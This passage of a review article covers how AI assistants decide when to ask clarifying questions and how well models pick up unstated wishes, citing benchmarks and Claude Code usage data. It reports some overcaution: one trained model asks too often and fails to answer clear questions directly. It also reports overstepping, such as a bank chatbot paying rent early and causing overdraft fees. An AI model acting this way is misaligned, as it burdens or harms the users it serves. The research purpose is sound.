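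Tang and colleagues used optimisation software to work out how much each of 235 missing facts mattered. For each fact, they calculated how much the safest plan could still lose if the assistant didn't know whether the fact was true. Unlike averaging over possible answers, this requires no probabilities. They also paired many facts that mattered with others that sounded just as important but didn't matter. Before making their first plan, three recent models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the ones that only sounded important.

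The value of a question can depend on what the assistant already knows. In a task about planning minibus rides, learning that no passenger may travel for more than 25 minutes made no difference to an assistant that knew only the records. But when the assistant knew everything else, not knowing that rule could lower its score by 14% of the best possible score. An assistant that considers one question at a time may therefore skip a question that becomes valuable only after another is answered.

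Dong and colleagues compared the value of information with the simpler rules in a guessing game. The model had to identify either an animal, for 1 point, or a patient's disease, for 10, and each question cost the same in both versions. A rule based on confidence stops asking at the same point in both, although a wrong diagnosis loses ten times as many points. The table shows the average scores with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. The researchers tried nine settings of the other methods and took the best result at each cost.

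| Cost per question | Value of information | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asks) |

The method did well when the penalty for asking a question was small, and it needed no tuning. But at the largest penalty it did worse than asking nothing, which shouldn't happen if the model's probabilities are right. The model must have overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that its probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals, so the method was weakest in the version of the game with the highest stakes.

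### Asking before it is too late

An answer loses value as the work goes on. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe an assistant that spends 30 steps building a table for a quarterly report before it finds out that the person meant fiscal quarters, not calendar ones. They put an upper limit on the value of an answer that arrives at time t:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t))

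C(t) is the share of the work so far that depended on the missing detail. To measure the decline, the researchers removed details from instructions and supplied them at fixed points, whether or not the model had asked. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded in one set of tasks.

| When the missing detail arrived | What to produce | Which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
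| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

A misunderstanding about what to produce affects nearly every step, so the assistant should clear it up before starting work. It can wait longer to ask which data to use, because it may find out by looking around. Data details that arrived at the end did more harm than good, perhaps because they disrupted nearly finished work. The samples were small, with 5 to 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of detail, so the percentages are rough.

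### REVOIR, step by step

Calculating the value of a question exactly would mean considering everything a person could want and everything they could say. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, approximate it with a program called REVOIR, which treats the conversation as an assistance game. One question from their tests is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" There are several versions of the film, and the person has one in mind. REVOIR proceeds as follows:

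1. A language model lists five things the person might mean, such as the 1947 original or the 1994 remake.
2. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far, and the program rescales the scores to add up to 1. Suppose the original gets 0.7, the remake gets 0.3 and the others get nothing.
3. The model drafts an answer and grades it against each possible meaning. "Edmund Gwenn" is right for the original and wrong for the remake, so its average grade is 0.7.
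4. The model drafts five questions, such as "Which version?" For each question, it simulates the person's reply under each possible meaning, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and grades that.
5. The program subtracts the cost of reading and writing. In the main tests, the assistant could use 100 words per message and the person 50 at no cost. Beyond that the cost rose steadily, reaching 1 at double the limit.
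6. If the best question now scores higher than the drafted answer, the program asks it and starts again with the reply. Otherwise it gives the answer.

When the person can correct mistakes, the program adds the value of a possible correction to the score for answering now. It simulates a correction for each meaning and sets the chance of being corrected to 1 minus the largest weight, here 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The added value can make acting first the better choice, as in the second row of the earlier table.

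Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions. One language model played the person, and another graded the final answer from 0 to 1. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The information-gain version was otherwise the same as REVOIR.

| Method | Grade, no corrections | Questions | Grade, with corrections | Questions | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
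| REVOIR | 0.54 | 1.9 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Information gain | 0.53 | 2.0 | 0.56 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Asks until confident | 0.52 | 3.9 | 0.54 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

REVOIR asked about half as many questions once the person could correct it, while the other two methods asked more. Its advantage in quality was small. The model scored 0.49 without any questions and only 0.62 even when it was given the correct answer to rephrase. Asking closed about a third of the gap between those scores.

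One model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, did better without asking questions. It answered the question about Santa with a list of four versions and their actors, and long answers like this outscored every method that asked questions. The grading didn't penalise length, but covering several readings of a question is often sensible for people too. It works when the asker wants a fact and doesn't mind reading more. It wouldn't have worked for Tim's phone, because calling both men would still have woken his boss.

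More reasoning didn't lead models to ask more questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also gave several models a standard prompt to think before choosing whether to ask or answer. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above "low", and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. The researchers concluded that the models used the extra reasoning to improve their answers to the question as they had read it, not to consider whether they had read it correctly.

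The gains were larger in a simulated kitchen, where the assistant had to make meals for people with unstated preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions in this setting satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. However, REVOIR had examples of other people's preferences. Without them it satisfied about 50%, so the examples account for roughly half of its lead. Even without the examples, it did as well as an assistant that always asked, with about one-eleventh of the questions.

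All the people in these tests were simulated. As a check, nine volunteers read some of the conversations about factual questions and said whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated person in 72 of 89 cases. But of the 18 answers that the simulated person had rejected, the volunteers would have rejected only 8. In six of the disagreements, the volunteers accepted an answer that conflicted with what the simulated person was supposed to have meant.

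Acting first relies on people noticing mistakes. In the earlier example, if the person notices only half of them, acting first yields 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.9, or about 0.84, and asking is again the better choice.

### Training models to ask

REVOIR calculates the value of each question as it goes, which takes many calls to a language model. The alternative is to train a model to ask good questions by itself. Ordinary chatbot training may discourage such questions. Annotators compare possible replies to a message, and the model learns to write replies like the ones they preferred. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that annotators prefer a complete answer, even one that presumes too much, to a question that hasn't helped the user yet.

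One way to judge a question is by the answer it leads to. This method simulates several people who send the same ambiguous message but mean different things by it. Each person replies to the model's question, the model answers, and the question is scored by how many people got the answer they wanted. If answering directly would have satisfied just as many people, the direct answer is chosen over the question.

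Llama 3 8B scored 25 out of 100 when it answered directly. A model that always asked first scored 31 when Zhang and colleagues trained it on ordinary preferences and 36.5 when they trained it on simulated outcomes. A version that could choose between asking and answering scored 29. In a test with the older Llama 2, that version correctly chose to answer directly 62% of the time, compared with 55% for random choice, so it had learned less about when to ask than about what to ask.

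*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) rewards questions that make an ideal answer more likely. GPT-4 writes the ideal answer with full knowledge of an invented person, for example that they are vegetarian and want a pasta recipe. The model being trained doesn't know this and has up to three turns to find out. For each task, the researchers simulated ten conversations, kept the one that most increased the probability of the ideal answer, and trained the model on it. After two rounds, a judge preferred the new model's answers to the original's on 72% of tasks.

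Andukuri and colleagues succeeded when they trained the model on its own answers as well as its questions. Training it only on its questions made it worse at answering. When they trained it on GPT-4's ideal answers, it began to make things up, probably because those answers used facts about the person that hadn't come up in the conversation.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) looks further ahead by simulating the next few turns after each possible reply. It rewards the model for how well the task turns out and how engaging the conversation is, minus a penalty for length. It is also the only one of these training methods with a sizeable test on real people, in which 201 participants each wrote a document with help from the trained model, the original model, or the original model prompted to ask questions.

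Training raised satisfaction by 17.6%. Participants also finished 10.4% faster with the trained model than with the original and 15.6% faster than with the prompted version, which often asked unnecessary questions. One participant complained that the prompted version "asked me the same questions over and over." Another said the trained model had also asked for information they had already given. The study can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the model's suggestions, which participants also liked.

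The trained model asked too often in a separate test. It asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but it also failed to answer 28% of clear questions directly, up from 10%.

Questions are more valuable when a misunderstanding would waste a lot of work. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to question people before a research program spends about half an hour writing a report. They make a detailed request vague by removing its details, then treat those details as the person's hidden wishes, along with others drawn from the guidelines for grading the report. The model learns first from written dialogues, then from conversations with a simulated person. The model gets full marks for asking one question at a time, half marks for two and none for more, and loses marks each time it repeats itself or strays from the subject.

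On one test, reports by OpenAI's research program scored 45 with these questions, 40 with the program's own questions and 37 with none. This test favours the method, because some of the hidden wishes came from the same kind of guidelines that determined the score. On a second test, which used profiles of real people, the score for how well the reports suited the person rose from 5.3 to 6.1 out of 10, a similar gain. However, the program's own questions and CollabLLM's did almost as well on that test.

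Results improved up to nine questions and declined at twelve. From three questions to nine, the share of hidden wishes the model uncovered rose from 14% to 27%, while the share of its questions that uncovered a wish fell from 43% to 36%. A simulated person doesn't mind answering nine questions, so these results don't show that an assistant should ask a real person that many.

Simulated people can also be too helpful. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for questions that make the person's true goal seem more likely. If the simulated person gives away the goal in reply to any question, the model earns the reward without learning to ask good ones, so the simulated person reveals information only when the question is specific and relevant. The simulated person in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) similarly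 answers only what was asked, in under 20 words, and objects to vague requests for more details.

Deng and colleagues' reward helped even though it measures uncertainty rather than value. Across five models, success on customer-service tasks rose by 3.7% with only 0.3 extra steps. A smaller comparison suggests that a question can sound good without being useful. When the researchers replaced the reward with another model's opinion of how good each question was, success on airline tasks, which weren't part of the training, was 8%, compared with 14% without questions and 17% with the original reward.

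### What people can't or won't tell

The worked example assumed that the person's answer would be true and complete. If answers are right only 75% of the time, following them yields 0.75, which is no better than guessing once the penalty for asking is subtracted. If they are right only 70% of the time, asking doesn't help even without a penalty, because the assistant's first guess was already that good.

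People often leave out facts that an assistant needs. Tang and colleagues ran 79 sessions with 19 people, who each played someone who knew about the latest changes to a plan. Their replies averaged just 24 letters and digits. When the assistant proposed a plan that wouldn't work, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without stating the fact needed to fix it. An ordinary simulated person did this only 7% of the time. The participants were playing a role and were told to answer only specific questions, so people may say more about their own affairs.

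A bare "no" is enough when there are only two possible readings, because it leaves one. If there are five, it leaves four, so the assistant may need several attempts. These corrections still worked fairly well in the study, where the share of plans that couldn't be carried out fell from 33% at the first attempt to 8% after up to two revisions.

People can also be sincerely wrong about why they do things. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have made a difference. An assistant that accepted their explanations would look for stockings with a finer knit, even though the knit was the same in every pair they compared.

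Nisbett and Wilson were writing about the causes of behaviour, and accepted that people know a good deal about their own plans and feelings. Tim, for example, knows which Jon he means. An assistant can therefore rely more on someone's answer about what they want to happen than on their answer about why they always take the same route home. If it needs to know the reason, it could change one thing at a time and see what the person does.

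People sometimes form a preference only when someone asks about it. One participant in Wu and colleagues' study praised the assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of." This is useful when a person has only a rough idea of what they want, but the question also helps to shape the answer. Irrelevant digits can change how much people say they would pay for chocolate, and the options an assistant lists could have a similar effect. Someone who is asked "Italian or Thai?" may choose Thai and never consider staying in. An assistant can reduce this risk by leaving room for other answers and by treating a newly formed preference as less settled than one the person has acted on for years.

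Finally, people get tired of questions. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to each one, and acknowledge that nobody yet has a good model of the effort involved. If the penalty started at 0.05 and doubled with each question, the fourth would carry a penalty of 0.4, which is more than a perfect answer is worth in the first row of the earlier table. Tired people may also stop giving real answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made their simulated person reply to some questions with remarks like "Just go with your best guess." As these remarks became more frequent, REVOIR's grades stayed steady, while those of models that simply reasoned about whether to ask fell. A real person who says this may be bored or may have no preference, but either way they are telling the assistant to stop asking.

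## How well current AI systems pick up unstated wishes

An assistant that has run out of questions has to act on what it has noticed. To call the right Jon, Tim's phone needed three abilities:

1. recognising a cue, such as the late hour
2. inferring the wish, which was to reach his brother
3. acting on that inference, by calling the brother or by checking with Tim if it was still unsure

If any of these steps fails, the phone may wake his boss, so the outcome alone doesn't show which step failed. Even an assistant that gets each step right 90% of the time gets all three right only 73% of the time, if its mistakes are independent.

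Researchers have tested all three abilities, but mostly on models that developers have since replaced. The scores are therefore a better guide to where the systems of 2025 and 2026 had trouble than to what the newest ones can do.

### Recognising cues on video

Ravi, Bargum and colleagues (2026), in *Social Signal Bench*, tested whether models could recognise ten states, including hesitation, confusion, interest and frustration, in video clips lasting 5 to 20 seconds. At least three trained raters had marked each clip and recorded how confident they were. The scoring gives partial credit for near misses:

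score = 2S / (N + W)

- W is the total weight of the states that the raters marked. A state that several raters marked confidently has a weight close to 1.
- S is the credit the model earns. It gets a state's full weight for an exact match, 66% for a closely related state and 33% for a more distant relative.
- N is the total weight of the model's guesses. A guess that matches nothing counts as 1.

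Suppose the raters' marks give uncertainty a weight of 0.9 and hesitation a weight of 0.6. A model that names only hesitation scores 0.57. If it also guesses confusion, which is closely related to uncertainty, its score rises to 0.80, whereas a standard measure would have lowered it for the extra guess.

The best general-purpose model, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 40.9 (scores are multiplied by 100), and four others came within 1.3 points of it. Five trained raters who saw only the clips averaged 38.9 on a sample of 313. Ravi and colleagues decline to rank people against models on this evidence. Their caution is justified because the reference answers pool the judgments of several raters who could see the surrounding conversation, and a short clip may not contain enough information to reproduce those answers.

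The low scores may reflect how ambiguous the cues are as much as how weak the models are. The raters who produced the reference answers often disagreed. Their agreement on interest was 0.19, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the reference answer was that a clip showed none of the ten states, the raters who saw only the clip agreed 47% of the time. The reference answers also record what observers perceived, which may not be what the person felt.

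Training on similar clips did help. A much smaller model that the researchers trained this way scored 44.0, the highest of all. However, the training and test answers came from the same kind of rater, so this model may partly have learned those raters' habits. Most of the researchers also work for a company, Interhuman AI.

Models may be worse at interpreting people who can't talk yet. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,208 clips of young children, who communicate largely through gaze, gesture and touch. The models were good at recognising the setting but much worse at identifying exactly what people were doing and how they were responding to each other. An assistant with this weakness could recognise a kitchen at breakfast time but miss that a child is reaching for the milk.

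*Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (2026), a preliminary study, compared how well people and programs could predict who would interact with a robot. People who saw only the movements of a stick figure did better than every program trained on the same kind of data, and vision-language models also did poorly. But people averaged only 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the study used only 100 recordings.

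### Inferring a need and choosing the moment

Most tests combine the three abilities in one score, but *PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) scored them separately. It tested 17 models in October 2026 with 1,000 questions about 630 video episodes of people together. Some questions were about who had said or done what, others about what someone needed, and others about whether, when and how to respond.

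The table shows scores for the three models that did best overall. For full marks, a model had to answer correctly, support the answer strongly with cues from the video, and reason soundly. A correct answer with ordinary support and acceptable reasoning earned 69%.

| What the model had to do | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise who said or did what | 92 | 89 | 92 |
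| Infer what someone needed | 70 | 69 | 67 |
| Decide whether and when to respond | 48 | 41 | 33 |
| Choose what to say | 79 | 79 | 75 |
| Choose what to do | 90 | 86 | 84 |

All three models were better at recognising cues than at inferring needs, and worst at timing. If we count only whether answers were right, Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged 85.7% across all question types, about the same as the 84.8% averaged by five people who answered a sample of 300 questions. On timing, however, the people were right 79% of the time and the best model 67%.

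Across all 17 models, half of the correct answers about timing cited weak or contradictory evidence, compared with 8% of other correct multiple-choice answers. Further training raised one small model's overall accuracy from 48% to 73%, but its accuracy on timing fell from 40% to 35%.

The models were also better at picking a need from a list than at describing it fully in their own words. Gemini 3.6 Flash did better than Claude Opus 5 on multiple-choice questions about needs. But on 35 questions without options, Claude answered 69% completely and Gemini 29%, though Gemini's answers were usually at least partly right. Questions without options are closer to what an assistant at home has to do, since it has no list to choose from.

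Models can answer many of the questions on this test without watching the video. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, got 64% right from the questions alone and 77% with the video and a transcript. Knowing what people usually want in a situation is useful, but it doesn't show that the model noticed anything about this person. The test also used recordings, so the models never had to decide when to act as events unfolded. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all now have newer models than the ones tested.

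### Using what someone believes

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and know. In a classic test, someone puts an object away and leaves, and another person moves it. A child who says the first person will look where they left it understands that people can hold false beliefs.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers came to disagree about whether AI systems can do this. In 2024, one group found that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tests and beat them at understanding irony and other non-literal language. But other researchers found that large models could pass a standard test and then fail a slightly altered version, such as one where the bag in the story was transparent, so the person could see what was in it.

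Defenders replied that many of these mistakes came from poor knowledge of the physical world. A model that had learned only from text had never seen a transparent bag, so it might not realise that the person could see inside, even if it could represent what the person believed. That explanation is weaker for the models that have long since replaced GPT-4, many of which also learn from images.

A second objection applies even to a model that passes every version. According to *DialToM* (2026), Riemer and colleagues (2025) distinguish literal theory of mind (predicting what others will do) from functional theory of mind (adapting one's own behaviour to them). They argue that a model's predictions about someone else may have no bearing on how it acts. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) relates this to a "knowing-doing gap", which here lies between the second and third abilities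 in the list above.

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) put teams of AI agents, usually two or three, in a simulated house. Each agent had private information, could enter only some of the rooms and could send only a few messages. For example, one agent might know which cabinet an object belonged in while another had to put it there. For each task, the researchers recorded whether the team completed it, then asked each agent what another agent believed, such as whether that other agent thought the fridge was open.

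The table shows the average success rate per attempt for four of the seven models.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Questions about beliefs | Hard tasks completed | Questions about beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

On the hard tasks, the models often described their partners' beliefs correctly and still failed. None of the seven models completed a single hard task in all three attempts. The researchers had checked that agents could complete each task when they shared all the information, so the house wasn't too difficult for them. Of the 40 failures the researchers examined, 37 came from how the agents handled what each of them knew. One agent sent the name of the right cabinet only after its partner had used the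 wrong one. Another kept asking a partner to do something in a room it couldn't enter.

On the standard tasks, however, both Gemini models scored higher on completing them than on answering questions. A model may sometimes do the right thing without being able to say what its partner believes, so neither score can stand in for the other. The completion scores were also lower because the researchers generated new tasks mostly from examples that earlier models had failed.

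Judging by the percentages, each model was tested on only 40 of the 150 tasks at each level. There was no human baseline. The agents' partners were other AI agents, so the results don't show how well a model would use its understanding of a person. GPT-5.4 and o3 are also out of date.

### Requirements that people expect but don't state

People often want an assistant to notice things they haven't mentioned. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether AI models do this, using 205 requests to an assistant operating a simulated iPhone. Each request looked simple but had further requirements that the assistant could discover by looking around the phone. These requirements fell into four categories, shown here with the share of requests that three of the leading models handled completely.

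| Category | Example of a request | What the person leaves unsaid | GPT-5.2-pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | Turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment | Let emergency contacts through | 51% | 30% | 46% |
| Catastrophic risk | Delete old documents to free up space | Keep current projects and anything without a backup | 48% | 50% | 36% |
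| Privacy and security | Forward an email thread to a new supplier | Remove internal comments about pricing | 48% | 41% | 30% |
| Accessibility | Help someone with poor eyesight set up a video call | Turn on larger text, high contrast and voice guidance | 42% | 39% | 39% |

GPT-5.2-pro had the highest overall success rate of the 16 models, at 48.3%. A request counted as a success only if the model met every requirement. GPT-5.2-pro met 73% of the requirements on average, so it usually did at least part of what the person wanted.

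An assistant can easily miss part of what a user wants. In one request, a user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, each wearing one of the colleague's earbuds. Connecting the earbuds is easy, but the phone is in stereo, so each listener would hear only one channel. Its balance is also set well to the right, so the one with the left earbud would hear much less. The assistant has to switch to mono, centre the balance, and press play again because switching to mono pauses the podcast.

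The researchers examined 156 attempts that met only some of the requirements. Often the assistant hadn't looked at the calendar or the current settings before acting, so it failed at the first of the three abilities. In other cases it turned on the main feature but left a related setting wrong, or changed something permanently without checking whether the change should be temporary.

The researchers kept a request only if at least one leading model did badly on it and at least one succeeded, so these scores don't mean that the assistants misunderstood half of everyday requests. Suppose a model mishandles 50 requests in 1,000, and its rivals mishandle a different 50. On a test of only those 100 requests, the model would score 50%, even though it handles 95% of all requests correctly. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also rewrote requests to make them harder.

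The test also had no human baseline. Reviewers checked that the requirements were reasonable, but a person asked to forward an email might not think to edit it either. And the assistant couldn't ask the user anything, although a short question before deleting someone's documents would often be the best way to help.

All three models in the table have newer successors, whose performance is hard to guess because scores didn't rise steadily with each release. GPT-5 handled 45% of the requests, GPT-5.1 21% and GPT-5.2 34%.

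### Asking when the wish is unclear

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether models ask questions and whether asking helps. They give the example of someone who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the person's current account and triggers overdraft fees.

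Their tests, published in November 2026, build on the work behind the robot that couldn't climb ladders. A typical problem has four goals, and the robot knows two of them. The model receives the robot's goals, the person's plan and the person's mistaken beliefs about the situation. It must name all of the person's goals and no others.

In the first experiment, none of the four mid-sized open models asked a question, but the instructions told them to give a final answer, so this is weaker evidence that they don't ask questions on their own. In the second, the researchers told three models to write questions first, and another language model played the person and answered the questions. The table shows how often two of these models named exactly the right goals.

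| Task | Gemma-4-26B, without asking | Gemma, after asking | Qwen3.5-27B, without asking | Qwen, after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Making sandwiches | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Delivering packages | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Exploring with rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Pointing satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking helped a lot with the blocks but made Qwen clearly worse at three of the other tasks. Small differences mean little, because some attempts timed out and each figure is based on 61 to 100 problems. The wording of the final request also mattered. When it included an explicit statement that the robot's goals were incomplete, asking helped Gemma in all five tasks and Qwen in three.

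Asking sometimes did harm, partly because the models inferred too much from the replies. After asking, 36% of Qwen's answers included goals that the person didn't have, up from 11% before. The simulated person was also unreliable. It sometimes wrongly said that the robot's list of goals was complete, and sometimes listed the hidden goals, which left the model little to infer. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of poor questions from that of poor answers, and it doesn't show how the leading commercial models would do.

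*PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find out how a person wants something explained. One patient may want reassurance in plain words, while another wants precise medical terms. The researchers turned ten existing tests, from mathematics to social reasoning, into conversations with simulated people who had hidden preferences of this kind. They told 21 models to find out these preferences before answering and allowed up to five turns. The simulated people answered each question but volunteered nothing else.

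For each model and test, they measured how far asking had closed the gap between a generic answer and an answer written with full knowledge of the person's preferences:

score = 100 × (after asking − generic) / (fully informed − generic)

If a generic answer is rated 3 out of 5 for how well it suits the person and a fully informed answer is rated 4, an answer rated 3.2 scores 20. An answer rated 2.9 scores −10, which means the model would have done better not to personalise it.

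The score was negative for 61 of the 210 combinations of model and test (29%). Each score is an average over many conversations, so 29% is not the share of conversations that went badly. The best result closed only about 40% of the gap. The models asked just 1.42 questions on average, though the paper also gives 1.48.

Asking more questions was associated with better results overall. But when the researchers set the number of questions, raising it made answers to mathematics and science problems suit people less well. Personalising also led to more wrong answers. Models solved 65.2% of the problems when they answered normally, 61.8% when they were given all the preferences at the start, and 60.1% when they had to ask. Most of the drop therefore occurred even when the models had all the preferences, because they had trouble meeting them while still getting the answer right.

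One weakness of the test is that it used language models to label which preferences mattered in each conversation. In a small check, these labels matched the majority view of three human annotators only 61.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. All 21 models tested, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now out of date.

### Questions in real use

The best evidence from real use concerns Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the difference grew as tasks became more complex. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic.

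Claude Code, at least, asks questions without a researcher telling it to. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, which may explain some of the contrast with the open models in Sikes and Sreedharan's first experiment. Claude Code also works with someone who can reply.

The table shows the most common reasons for stopping.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
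|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
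| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they were asking for | 5% |

Only 13% of Claude's stops were explicitly to clarify a request. Offering a choice of approaches is another way to learn what someone wants, and it is considerate because the person only has to pick. When people interrupted Claude, they supplied context or corrections nearly a third of the time. Claude might have avoided some of these interruptions by asking sooner, but the data don't show how many.

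Comparing how often Claude stops to ask questions with how often people interrupt it is a poor test of understanding, because an assistant that constantly asked pointless questions would also stop more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The interruption rate also depends on how people supervise. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, but experienced users were twice as likely to let Claude work without approving each step. They probably interrupted more because they had checked less beforehand, not because Claude understood them less well.

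Figures from Anthropic's staff come closer to measuring whether the help improved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, and the number of times staff had to step in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models, better instructions or a change in the tasks could each explain part of these changes.

All of these figures come from one company, which used Claude itself to classify the sessions, and they predate its current models. Nearly all the sessions involved software, where people can run the code and see whether it works. People may take much longer to notice a misunderstanding about a letter or a holiday. Like the recordings of people saying "Huh?", the data include only the occasions when somebody stopped, so they don't measure how often Claude misread a request and neither side noticed.

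## Helping without knowing exactly what the person wants

An assistant often has to act while a request could still mean several things. Behaviour alone can't settle which meaning is right, so the assistant needs some other basis for deciding. Researchers and developers have suggested shared customs, the standards of a role, the value of keeping options open, and written guidance from the company that made the assistant. Each adds an assumption about the person that somebody has to choose.

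### Terms nobody wrote down

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function with a contract. An ideal contract would cover every possible situation, but people can't foresee everything, and writing it all down would take too long. Even a seemingly complete agreement, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, leaves out that the buyer doesn't mean to pay for rotten peas and that neither side expects a delivery if a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

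Incomplete contracts still work because courts and customs supply the missing terms. In the paper's main example, an employer pays a worker for each box she carries across a room. The contract doesn't mention vases because there were none when she took the job, but later a vase of water appears in her path. A robot that earns reward only for moving boxes would ignore the vase and knock it over, but the worker walks round it. She knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or fire her, that other employers might hear about it, and that she would feel guilty. She also knows that these unwritten terms have limits and don't require her to finish the job if her employer locks her out.

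The right action depends on what the people concerned would condemn, so a programmer can't settle it by adding a rule about vases or telling the robot to disturb its surroundings as little as possible. Suppose the boxes contain medical equipment that injured patients need urgently, and nobody cares about the vase. If there is no time to go round, the worker should knock it over. Doing so could be wrong if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want assistants to predict what people would condemn, as humans do, instead of following a fixed list of norms. They also suggest giving the robot a substitute for guilt, by making it count predicted disapproval as a loss.

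They conjecture this in their paper but don't test it. Language models have since learned a lot about customs from human writing, but they still often miss unwritten terms, as the simulated iPhone tests showed.

The paper also considers wants that nobody can measure. Teachers paid according to test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, an assistant that plans someone's walks can measure how long they take but not how pleasant the streets are, so it may serve the person better by trying less hard to save time.

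This approach assumes that the person wants what their community would consider reasonable. Nobody in particular chose the community's norms, although a designer chooses which community the assistant learns them from. The norms can be wrong for this person. For example, an assistant that follows custom would order a birthday cake for someone who dislikes cake. An unwritten term in a contract applies only where the two sides haven't agreed on something else. The person could likewise override the custom, but they would have to foresee the cake and forbid it, which is the kind of effort a good helper is supposed to spare them.

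### The standards of a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that an assistant should try to reconstruct a person's reward function. A reward function puts every outcome on one scale. Someone torn between a job abroad and caring for a parent may have no such scale, and may only work out a preference when they have to decide. Their preferences may also change later, or differ between home and work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think reward functions suit narrow tasks, such as choosing a route, in which people are willing to trade one consideration against another.

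An alternative standard proposed for a general assistant is to do what a good assistant would do. People already rely on such standards with each other. New patients don't expect a doctor to know how they would rank every possible outcome, but they do expect the doctor to explain the options, keep their secrets and ask before operating. The bank chatbot that paid the rent early and triggered overdraft fees failed by this standard, because it could have checked the balance first without knowing anything unusual about the customer.

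The added assumption is that the standards people in general should expect of an assistant will also serve this person well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that everyone with a stake in these standards should negotiate and agree on them. They present this as part of a research agenda, and for now developers mostly set the standards.

A role's standards, like customs, can be wrong for a particular person. Most good assistants would urge a student to sleep before an exam, but she may know that she does best when she revises all night. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, warns that an AI system risks disempowering people if it substitutes its own value judgments for theirs, even with good intentions. The researchers argue that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that developers shouldn't train assistants to embody a fixed set of "good"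 values.

A defender of roles could fairly reply that a good assistant leaves the student's sleep to the student. The role can show the assistant which decisions belong to the person, but the assistant still has to find out what the person would decide.

### Measuring what the person can do

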